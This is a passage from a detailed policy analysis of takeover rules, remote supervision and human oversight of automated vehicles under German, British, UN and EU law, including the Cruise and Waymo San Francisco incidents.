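Under German law, the duty to take over without delay begins with the signal. British law lets the user-in-charge spend the whole period after a demand looking at the traffic before touching the wheel, and taking control early ends the legal protection early. Drivers therefore have a reason to check the traffic first, which an increasingly loud alarm discourages, but only if they know the rule and remember it while the alarm is sounding.

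### Why Britain requires no action without a demand

The British scheme comes from *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that advise on law reform. The report recommended that a user-in-charge should have to be receptive to a transition demand, but that the system's safety should not depend on the user noticing anything else.

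The Commissions reasoned partly that people who are allowed to stop watching the road are poorly placed to notice, unprompted, that something has gone wrong and to work out what to do about it. They also wanted a firm line between driver assistance and self-driving. In their view, a system that needs a person to spot its failures should not be authorised as self-driving. Calling that person a passenger until something goes wrong, and a driver after that, would blur the line.

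The contrary view, that a driver must sometimes intervene without a request, has respectable support. Under SAE's definition of Level 3, the fallback user should respond to an evident vehicle failure, such as a broken suspension part, even if the system makes no request. In their 2018 consultation, the Commissions asked whether it should be an offence for a user-in-charge to do nothing while aware of a risk of serious injury, but the Act contains no such offence.

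In the rumble strip example, a British user-in-charge who kept reading would commit no driving offence. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable to anyone injured in an accident that a car causes while driving itself.

| Situation | Germany | Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| System driving normally | Driver may turn away but must stay ready to perceive | User-in-charge need not monitor, and has immunity from driving offences |
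| Transition demand begins | Driver must take over without delay | User-in-charge has until the end of the transition period |
| Nobody takes over | Driver is presumed at fault if a crash follows | Immunity ends with the transition period |
| Obvious fault, no demand | Driver must take over without delay | No duty to take over, and immunity continues |

The German rule keeps the driver as an extra safeguard against faults that the software misses, and some drivers would no doubt prevent a crash. But a person who feels the car hit a rumble strip would look up even without a legal duty to do so. If a driver fails to look up, the rule mostly determines who is to blame. It requires drivers to act without ensuring that they have the understanding of the situation that Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the takeover experiments give little reason to expect that understanding from someone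 absorbed in reading.

The British rule also has a drawback. A user-in-charge who sees a danger and takes the wheel becomes the driver again and loses the immunity they would have kept by doing nothing. Most people would try to avoid the crash anyway, but the rule still depends on sound authorisation, because the law no longer requires anyone in the car to make up for a fault that the regulator and the manufacturer failed to find.

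Britain's Automated Vehicles Act received royal assent in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced full implementation for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no user-in-charge can rely on the immunity before then. Since 2022, the Highway Code has allowed people in a listed self-driving car to watch the built-in screen while the car drives itself, provided they can take over when prompted, but holding a phone remains illegal.

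## What do the UN rules adopted in 2026 change?

German and British law leave the length of a takeover warning to technical vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted a new set of these rules, which covers far more than motorway lane keeping. Regulation 157 prescribes signals and times, whereas the new rules mostly require manufacturers to prove that their own arrangements are safe.

### One set of rules under two agreements

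WP.29 adopted the rules twice because its members belong to two agreements. UN Regulation 185 is a type-approval rule under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly intervenes after the vehicles are on the road.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one fifth of them object within six months, the regulation would be adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. A country can accept the regulation but declare that it will not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit this procedure. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expected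 them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The June vote established the global regulation, but the regulation binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into its own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each party should start that process for all or part of the text and must explain in writing if it cannot. NHTSA is for now consulting on new voluntary guidance until July 2027. China's representative said in January 2026 that her country's own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

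Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). Unlike Regulation 157, it does not restrict systems to roads without pedestrians and cyclists. Instead, the manufacturer defines the conditions in which its system can drive, known as the operational design domain. WP.29 also amended about 90 older regulations so that they still work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

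### Features with and without a fallback user

The new rules apply to "features", meaning automated driving functions designed for a particular domain, such as motorways in dry weather. An ADSF-1 feature can rely on a fallback user to take over, while an ADSF-2 feature must work without one. The two types correspond roughly to Levels 3 and 4, so the motorway reader's system would be an ADSF-1.

A car with an ADSF-2 may have a person at the wheel, but its safety must not depend on them. Once the vehicle leaves its domain, both types must aim to stop in a safe place, in line with the traffic rules. SAE proposed this wording for the official guidance to correct a suggestion that an ADSF-2 could meet a lower standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

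An ADSF-1 may hand over tasks that it cannot do itself. Suppose a police officer is waving traffic onto the hard shoulder to get past a crash. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, giving control to the fallback user can be an appropriate response, as long as the system handles the officer's instructions during the handover. This is sensible because software may misread hand signals, but the fallback user may have been reading a moment earlier, and the scene would confuse even a driver who had been watching the road.

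### What replaces the transition demand

Regulation 185 calls the handover a "deactivation procedure", which either the driver or the system can start. When the system starts it, the procedure serves the same purpose as the transition demand in Regulation 157.

Before handing over, the system must check that the user is ready, or "suitably engaged" in the regulation's terms. The adopted test includes whether the user is touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. It resembles Regulation 157's test for a driver who takes hold of the wheel and has the same weakness, because it does not show what the user has understood.

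If the handover fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition, the new name for the minimal risk condition. The rules specify when it must do this but not how. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. Regulation 157 is much more specific, limiting braking to 4 m/s² and requiring hazard lights. It also keeps the system off after such a stop until the driver restarts the engine. A British paper from autumn 2026 still lists deactivation after a stop of this kind among the open questions for the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs).

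The new rules also appear to drop the ten-second wait. Summaries of the rules and of later proposed amendments give no takeover time in seconds. They refer instead to the "time available for transition", which varies with the situation.

A simple calculation shows how much it can vary. If the car is a distance d from the point where automated driving must end, travels at speed v and brakes at rate a, the time it can spend waiting for the driver is

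t = (d − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v

A car braking at 4 m/s² from 95 km/h needs 87 m to stop. It can wait 15.6 seconds before braking if roadworks begin 500 m ahead, but only 4.3 seconds if they begin 200 m ahead. A fixed ten-second wait would give the driver less time than is available in the first case, and in the second the car would still be moving when it reached the roadworks.

### The manufacturer's safety case

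In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's own safety work and reports from use on the road (meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Overall, a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

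To show that a system meets this standard, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For a Level 3 car, one claim might be that fallback users take over safely when prompted. The argument could be that the camera detects sleeping drivers, the warning gets the attention of people absorbed in something else, and they then have enough time to take over. Each step needs evidence, such as error rates for the camera and trials with ordinary drivers. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations, track tests and road trials are credible.

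The manufacturer also needs a safety management system that covers how it develops, produces and monitors the vehicles over their whole life. Auditors must examine this system. Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must promptly report critical events and send regular reports on wider trends. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data about its automated driving.

The rules are much less clear about how much evidence is enough. One paragraph calls for "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number used. The revised wording dropped references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

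This omission is unfortunate for takeovers. Suppose a manufacturer tests 60 people once each and all of them take over in time. If the true share of late takeovers is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^60, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.05. The trial therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one takeover in 20 is late. The manufacturer could present 60 successes out of 60 as strong evidence in its safety case, and an authority that did not ask about sample size might accept it.

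### Should the law set a number?

A fixed time is easy to check. A technical service can measure whether a car begins to stop sooner than ten seconds after the takeover demand, and every approved car gives its driver at least that long. But nobody has shown that ten seconds is the right figure. The minimum is the same at 60 km/h and 130 km/h, whether the driver is glancing at the news or has a laptop on their knees. A company that complies with it has no legal reason to find out whether its customers need more time.

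The safety case puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, much as Ben Green wants for human oversight in general. A company that relies on a fallback user must produce evidence that fallback users can do the job. The company can also fit the warning to its own sensors, speeds and customers, and revise it when the software changes.

The company also chooses the evidence, which is a weakness. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, welcomed the safety case in its comments to NHTSA but warned that it could become a "documentation exercise" without independent review. It also thought that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver was insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Under draft guidance, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, so two companies could set different standards.

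Consumer Reports was writing about the United States. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority must accept the safety case before the manufacturer can sell the car, which removes much of the danger of self-certification. But the authority needs a basis for rejecting a claim that six seconds is enough. A British paper on the regulation's drafting found that some requirements had no specific provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions had no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs).

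The two approaches are compatible. A rule could set a minimum time for ordinary handovers and still make the manufacturer prove that the drivers of its cars do not need longer. There is a good case for such a minimum, because the slowest drivers matter most and no company will have observed thousands of real takeovers before it starts selling cars.

Reports from the road could help correct mistakes later, if they cover takeovers. Consumer Reports wanted each incident report to state whether the system had asked a person to intervene or begun an automatic stop. It also wanted companies to report the distance driven with the system on, since a count of crashes means little without it. Near misses might reveal a problem sooner than crashes. The European Commission tested simple measures of danger on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front separated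 crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A similar measure could show whether drivers follow too closely just after taking over, although the Commission's test did not cover takeovers.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, points out in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that showing a vehicle can drive itself does not ensure that everyday drivers will know how to use it safely. It wants regulators not to underestimate what they ask of fallback users, and not to hold users responsible while the system is driving.

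### The October 2026 proposals

Within four months of the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) were asking for more protection during handovers. They submitted amendments to a meeting in Sydney in October 2026. The table compares the main amendments, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, with Regulation 157.

| Subject | October 2026 proposals | Regulation 157 |
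|---|---|---|
| Signals | Visual signal plus sound or vibration until the handover ends | Visual signal plus sound, vibration or both |
| Escalation | Stronger signals if the user is not re-engaging within an expected time, easing off once they are | Stronger signals after four seconds at the latest, lasting until the demand ends |
| Vibration | Compulsory when the user must respond immediately | Compulsory once the demand has escalated, unless the car is standing still |
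| Other activities | Car suspends activities that it provides and permits only during automated driving | Car's own screen goes dark, except for driving information |
| Transfer of control | System reduces its control gradually and may increase it again if the car responds unsafely | System switches off when the driver takes over, though some steering support may fade out |
| Readiness | User can physically reach the controls, looks at the relevant areas and has responded appropriately | Driver who takes hold of the wheel must also have eyes or head directed to the driving task |
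| No takeover | Automatic stop if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out | Automatic stop may begin after ten seconds or more |
| Too little time from the start | Automatic stop without a handover | Demand as soon as the system detects the event |

Much of this would restore what Regulation 157 already requires. Governments are asking for a visible signal with a sound or vibration, which suggests that the adopted text leaves a lot to the manufacturer.

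The proposal on escalation improves on Regulation 157's four-second rule because the alarm would depend on what the driver is doing. A driver who was checking the mirrors might not feel pressed to grab the wheel. The benefit depends on how well the car can recognise that a driver is re-engaging.

The new definition of readiness would help the same driver. An amendment in May 2026 called for a gaze directed at "the" relevant area, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The sponsors want to allow several areas, so that looking in the mirror or at the next lane would count. They would also drop the requirement to touch the steering wheel, as long as the user is in a position to operate the controls.

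A gradual transfer could reduce the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues observed after a handover. The car would keep assisting while the driver got used to steering, and could take over again if the driver began to lose control. However, the system may resist a correct swerve, which is also a drawback of Regulation 157's exception for dangerous inputs.

The proposal for cases where the driver has too little time to take over would change the most. When a car detects missing lane markings only three seconds ahead, Regulation 157 requires the car to demand a takeover immediately. Under the proposal, the car would keep control and stop. This would probably mean more cars stopped on motorways but fewer drivers taking over unprepared.

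Another amendment would allow the car to give advance notice that the user should get ready, without starting the deactivation procedure. A car could then announce its exit two minutes ahead while the user keeps watching the news on its screen. Under Regulation 157, the countdown starts with the transition demand itself. Zhang and colleagues had argued for this kind of earlier notice rather than new types of alarm.

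The sponsors also address people who ask for control when the system does not need them to drive. An ADSF-2 would start a handover only if it judged the person available to drive, so a passenger who woke up and pressed the button might not be given control. If a handover requested by the user fails, the system could keep driving instead of stopping, but it would have to tell the user why. Regulation 157 is less strict when a driver presses the button, requiring only that the driver is holding the steering wheel when the system switches off.

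The summaries of these amendments contain no number of seconds. "Expected time" and "time available" would still come from the manufacturer. That is unlikely to change soon, because the working group responsible for amendments decides by consensus and its proposals have to be "performance based and technology neutral". Its first meeting is due to begin in The Hague on 7 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group should produce its first round of drafts by January 2028 and its last by January 2029. Authorities may therefore approve the first cars under Regulation 185 well before any of these protections apply.

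### Falling back to assisted driving

In December 2025, while the rules were in draft, Germany and Britain proposed allowing an automated system to fall back to assisted driving (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*). The car would go from Level 3 or 4 to Level 2, and the driver would have to watch the road. Regulation 157 forbids this when the system it covers switches off. The change from automated to assisted driving is on the working group's list for the coming years, so governments have yet to settle it.

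The proposal has some merit. A driver who has just looked up from a screen might be safer if the car kept itself in its lane for another half-minute, so that the driver could concentrate on locating the other vehicles.

But the car would feel almost the same to the driver before and after the change, while the driver's duties would be completely different. A driver who missed the signal could keep reading even though they were now responsible for spotting a stationary van. The introduction to Regulation 171 on EUR-Lex warns that the better an assistance system is, the less drivers tend to supervise it, to the point of mistaking it for full automation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* argues that looking at the road does not guarantee that a driver is mentally ready. A driver who has just stopped reading seems especially likely to look without taking much in.

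Legal responsibility would change with the mode, since a driver using assistance remains responsible for the driving. In Britain, a user-in-charge would lose immunity even though the car was still doing most of the steering. If regulators allow this kind of fallback, the car should at least have to confirm that the driver knows about the change before it happens, and keep checking afterwards that they are watching the road.

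### Regulation 157 without any new cars

Regulation 157 remains in force alongside the new rules. A manufacturer of a motorway system will therefore be able to follow that regulation, with its fixed signals and ten-second takeover period, or make its own safety case under Regulation 185, which also covers other roads.

Hardly anyone currently uses the older regulation, Regulation 157. Germany's vehicle authority had granted only two Level 3 approvals under it, for the Mercedes-Benz and BMW systems that the companies decided to drop in early 2026. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages collected the reasons from company statements and press reports. When Mercedes presented the new S-Class in January, it said it would not build Level 3 into new cars for the time being. The costs were apparently too high for the demand, and the company is concentrating on advanced Level 2 systems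 for city traffic and country roads. BMW said the cost did not match customer demand. Its system needed expensive sensors and computers, and drivers could use it only in limited conditions.

Buyers paid about €6,000 extra for either system. BMW's system let drivers read in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The number of buyers is not public.

The companies' explanations do not mention the takeover rules. The speed limit in Regulation 157 did not hold them back either, because it has been 130 km/h since 2023 and neither system came close to that. A 2022 study for the innocam.NRW network, which the Wissenschaftliche Dienste summarise, did see a legal obstacle to Level 3 in Germany. The 2017 Act had not fully released drivers from liability while the car drove itself, and it was unattractive to companies that sell worldwide because it applied in only one country. Regulation 185 may help with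 the second problem but leaves liability to national law.

Level 2 is cheaper to build because the driver watches the road, and it can work on many more roads. Mercedes and Volkswagen were aiming to put Level 4 robotaxis into service with German business customers in 2026. A robotaxi doesn't depend on a fallback user taking the wheel in time, but it may still need help from a person elsewhere.

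## Who can intervene when the vehicle has no driver?

A driverless taxi has no fallback user to respond to a transition demand. German law instead assigns the vehicle a technical supervisor, a person outside it who can deactivate the automated driving and approve manoeuvres but does not steer.

Germany created this role in 2021 in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act. These sections cover vehicles at roughly Level 4, which may operate only in areas that an authority has approved. An ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), added the details.

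The technical supervisor's role stems largely from the Vienna Convention, which at the time required every moving vehicle to have a driver, without exception. The German government relied on a 2018 resolution of the UN's road safety forum to argue that driverless operation was compatible with the treaty if a person could at least switch the system off, from any distance. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the approach as "No driver" and "No remote driving", with technical supervision in line with the convention. Article 34bis has since given countries another way to satisfy the treaty, so the case for a supervisor now depends more on what that person can achieve.

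### A blocked lane, step by step

If a van broke down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, a human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round it. A vehicle that obeys every traffic rule would wait behind the van indefinitely. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that became the 2021 act, uses a similar case to explain the procedure.

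The vehicle first has to detect that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It then puts itself into the minimal risk condition, which German law defines as standing still in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

Next, the vehicle proposes one or more ways to continue, such as passing the van on the left, and sends the supervisor data for judging the situation. Section 1e requires it to signal the need for a decision with "sufficient time reserve". The act uses the same phrase for Level 3 cars and gives no number in either case. The supervisor is under much less time pressure than a Level 3 driver, because the vehicle is normally standing still when the request arrives.

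The supervisor then assesses the proposed manoeuvre. Under the government's draft, the supervisor had to release a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. Read literally, this gave the supervisor no room to refuse. The transport committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), added that the supervisor must evaluate the manoeuvre and may release it only if it does not endanger traffic safety.

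Once the supervisor has approved the manoeuvre, the vehicle carries it out and keeps checking for danger. If a cyclist appears from behind the van, the vehicle must not drive on merely because the supervisor approved the manoeuvre a few seconds earlier. If the vehicle supports it, the supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre. The act expressly requires the vehicle to check such an instruction and, if it would endanger people, to refuse it and return to the minimal risk condition.

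The supervisor can therefore veto the manoeuvre or release the vehicle to make it. The vehicle stays behind the van until the supervisor releases it, and even then the software chooses the path and speed. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the supervisor has real but narrow causal power. The supervisor's epistemic access depends almost entirely on what the vehicle transmits, so the supervisor will probably miss the cyclist if the cameras don't capture them.

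The official reasons give other examples, such as a traffic light stuck on red or a slow drive to the nearest lay-by to let passengers out. They exclude sudden disturbances during driving, such as a child running into the road, which the vehicle has to handle alone because a remote person could not react in time.

### Stopping without the supervisor

Passengers can also deactivate the vehicle. The committee added this option after discussions with consumer advocates and described it as an emergency stop that would make passengers feel safer. The vehicle then brings itself to the minimal risk condition, as it does when the supervisor deactivates it, and nobody takes over the driving.

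A passenger could therefore intervene in the rumble strip case. German law requires a Level 3 driver to intervene, but the 2021 act puts no such duty on passengers. It places duties on the keeper, the supervisor and the manufacturer. The vehicle's safety can hardly depend on a passenger pressing the button, because the passenger may be a child or asleep.

The vehicle must also stop by itself if the radio link to the supervisor fails or an intruder gains access to that link. In its reasons for the rule, the government calls for a backup connection in case one fails. The rule keeps the vehicle from driving on when nobody can intervene, but a communications failure then leaves it stationary.

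For crashes, the ordinance lists measures that let emergency crews shut down the automated functions safely and visibly. Crews need to know that a damaged vehicle will not start moving while they work on it.

### One engineer, how many vehicles?

Under the AFGBV, a technical supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, vehicle, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise. Anyone with more than three penalty points on the licence register is ineligible.

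But the engineer need not make every decision. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the vehicle trade. Helpers with the right licence may release manoeuvres themselves. They must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns, far more than the law requires of someone who buys a Level 3 car.

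Supervisors must respond to the vehicle's signals but don't have to watch it constantly. The Bundesregierung calls this kind of check an "Evidenzkontrolle". Supervisors must approve or refuse manoeuvres, deactivate the system without delay when the vehicle indicates this is necessary, and assess the vehicle's reports about its condition. When the vehicle stops in the minimal risk condition, they must immediately contact any passengers and make the scene safe, if necessary by calling the emergency services.

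Neither the act nor the main provisions of the ordinance limit the number of vehicles per supervisor. The official reasons allow one person to supervise several vehicles if that person can still perform the duties for each. The keeper must show that deactivation and release are possible at all times in the operating area, and the authority must withdraw its approval if they no longer are. A keeper with too few staff can therefore lose its approval, but the rule sets no staffing ratio or response time.

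The supervisor must also be a natural person. The government excluded institutions because it feared that their internal organisation would interfere with the supervisor's duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, proposes letting companies serve as supervisors, with clearly assigned roles among their staff, because this would make large fleets easier to run. The ordinance, last amended in May 2026, still requires a natural person.

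Bitkom has a point, since no single engineer can cover a fleet day and night. Parliament's committee expected keepers to hire a service company with several employees, but recognised that this would make it hard for an injured person to find out how the supervisor had reacted. The act therefore lets people with a claim after an accident ask the keeper for the relevant data, including whether anyone had released a manoeuvre. The keeper must also store data on transmission delay and bandwidth when a supervisor intervenes or a crash occurs, so the record can show whether the images reached the supervisor late.

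Supervisors face milder liability than drivers. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, supervisors are liable under general tort law if they culpably neglect their duties, but unlike drivers, they are not presumed to be at fault. The Library of Congress (2021) notes in its summary of the act that the keeper must take out additional insurance for the supervisor.

### When a person outside does steer

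Germany treats remote driving separately from autonomous driving. The Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* stresses that under the 2021 act, only the vehicle's own functions steer it. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance, the StVFernLV, has allowed a person outside a vehicle to steer it.

A remote driver needs a continuous picture and cannot look after a second vehicle at the same time. Delay also matters far more to a remote driver than to a supervisor. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so with a lag of a fifth of a second it is nearly 3 m further on than the picture shows. The same lag makes no practical difference to a supervisor deciding whether a stationary vehicle may pass a van.

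The AFGBV permits manual control from outside the vehicle only within 6 m and at walking pace, so anyone driving faster must sit inside. After a defect, the supervisor must ensure that the vehicle moves only under manual control until someone has repaired it. Under these rules, somebody has to travel to the vehicle to move it, because a person in a distant control room may not drive it.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles, provides for a "remote intervention operator", a role similar to the German supervisor's. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes, but the system keeps driving. The regulation also covers "dual mode" vehicles, which have a driver's seat and can drive themselves without supervision. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, these may switch between manual and automated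 driving only at a standstill. A driver therefore does not have to take over at 95 km/h, but the vehicle must stop first. In May 2026 manufacturers could still obtain approval under the regulation only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

### The Cruise vehicle that moved again

Under all these rules, a stationary vehicle counts as the safe outcome. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows that much can go wrong between a vehicle's first stop and its final one.

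A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, but might have kept it in place after a frontal one. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the accident for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

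Pulling over is normally good practice, and Regulation 157 allows it. In this case it was dangerous, but the vehicle lacked the one fact needed to detect the danger. A remote assistant who was only watching could hardly have helped, because a car travelling at 12 km/h covers 6 m in under two seconds. The assistant could have helped only if the vehicle had been required to request approval before moving.

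It is unclear whether German law would have required the Cruise car to get a supervisor's approval before moving again. A vehicle without conventional controls may leave the minimal risk condition only if its supervisor initiates the move, and the supervisor must first investigate why it stopped. But the Cruise car had a steering wheel and pedals, and a court might treat its second movement as part of reaching the safest place, which a vehicle may do on its own.

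California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds to a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

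A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point. Videos showed Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes remote "fleet response" agents who advise Waymo's cars by answering questions in particular situations. An agent's answer, like the German supervisor's approval, helps the software decide what to do next.

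The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car also sent a request for confirmation that its choice was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, while a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some of the resulting delays added to the congestion. IoT Insider reports that Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it was first deploying the cars.

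On this account, the demand for human confirmation directly caused some of the blockages, though it may not have been the only cause. The power cut also took down mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) emphasises the danger when robotaxis lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo also has an interest in showing that its cars could handle the junctions. The figure of 7,000 crossings is impressive, but it does not show how many cars needed an answer first or how long the others waited.

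A remote desk can fail quickly, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one agent looks after 20 cars. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes a minute. The agent is busy for 20 minutes of the hour, and most cars get an answer almost at once.

During a power cut, each of the 20 cars might send the agent a question after every three minutes of driving. The agent can still answer only one a minute, so each car gets an answer every 20 minutes, driving for three of them and standing still for the other 17. The cars wait this long even though the agent has made no mistake and all 20 may be able to cross the junctions.

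Staffing for an average day fails because the cars' requests for help are not independent. One power cut, flood or faulty software update can trigger help requests from the whole fleet at once. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS). An agent who deals with each car separately may approve a manoeuvre that the car cannot carry out until somebody moves the car in front.

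A duty to ask a human first might have spared the pedestrian in the 2023 San Francisco case, but such requests helped to block the city's streets in 2025. Whether a vehicle should wait for a human depends on whether its system can interpret the situation and how much harm the delay would cause. After an unexplained collision, a car should stay where it is until someone has looked, and such collisions are rare enough for a remote team to handle. Dark traffic lights, by contrast, are familiar and covered by a known rule, and a power cut produces hundreds of them at once.

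### The same power cut under German rules

A German fleet would probably need fewer confirmations at dark junctions, because the vehicle must be able to obey the traffic rules in its operating area without help. A mobile network failure would be harder to manage. Every vehicle that lost its radio link would have to stop, and those without a steering wheel could not set off again until the link was restored and the supervisor initiated the move.

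The supervisor would also have to investigate each stop and document the result before ending it. This is a sensible precaution for one vehicle with a suspicious fault, but it would lengthen the queue if 100 vehicles had all stopped for the same obvious reason. If a stationary vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, the ordinance prioritizes its immediate removal and allows the investigation to follow, but someone would still have to reach the vehicle through the jam.

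The approval procedure may not reveal this weakness in advance. Under the AFGBV, an authority assessing whether an operating area is suitable must disregard unforeseeable circumstances, such as those resulting from force majeure. But it is foreseeable that a city will eventually have a power cut, even if nobody can predict the date, so an authority could reasonably ask how the fleet would cope with one.

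### How long is a stop safe?

A vehicle that stops to wait for a remote human to respond is mostly a nuisance in a side street, but it is dangerous on a motorway, where German traffic rules forbid drivers to stop even on the hard shoulder. The danger depends partly on how long the vehicle stands still, but the definition of the minimal risk condition does not include duration.

Suppose a driverless car stops in a lane used by 1,500 vehicles an hour, or 25 a minute, and one approaching driver in 10,000 fails to react in time. If the car stays there for ten minutes, 250 vehicles have to brake or change lane, and the chance of a crash is about 2.5%. If it moves off after one minute, the chance is about 0.25%. The failure rate is invented, and the danger soon shifts to the tail of the traffic jam, but the calculation shows why a slow response from the remote operator can itself be a safety problem.

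Stopping can still be the best choice available, because a vehicle with failing sensors may be more dangerous moving than stationary. But the time gained by stopping helps only if somebody uses it to move the vehicle or protect the scene.

### From single vehicles to fleets

Waymo eventually dealt with the power cut by sending the whole fleet a single instruction to pull over and park, then bringing the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. In January 2026 the company said it was rolling out an update giving its cars more information about regional power cuts, which should let them make more decisions without human help.

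Since July 2026, California has also required manufacturers to be able to direct their fleets away from an area within two minutes of an emergency official sending the instruction. The requirement comes from Assembly Bill 1777, which passed in 2024 after complaints about robotaxis at emergency scenes. An outsider can test whether manufacturers meet this time limit, but it covers orders to the fleet, not responses to a single car waiting for advice.

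German authorities could set similar limits without new legislation. The AFGBV lets them attach conditions to an operating area at any time if needed to keep the approval requirements met. A permit could specify how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee, how quickly supervisors must respond, and how many simultaneous requests the operator must handle in a drill before carrying passengers.

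## What does Article 14 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 14, the EU AI Act's general rule on human oversight, lists what the person overseeing an AI system must be able to do. It covers systems that sort job applicants, assess benefit claims and match faces to a watch list, but it sets no response times, whereas German authorities can write one into the permit for a driverless fleet. The Act leaves it largely to companies and a technical standard, still in draft, to determine how well and how fast the person must be able to act.

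### Five abilities

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks covered include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse arguably includes a recruiter accepting every recommendation to save time.

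Paragraph 3 gives the provider two ways to achieve this, which it may use separately or together. It can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen where the user must enter a reason before a rejection goes out. It can also identify measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly check of rejected applications.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

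- (a) to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly and monitor how it runs, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies
- (b) to remain aware of automation bias
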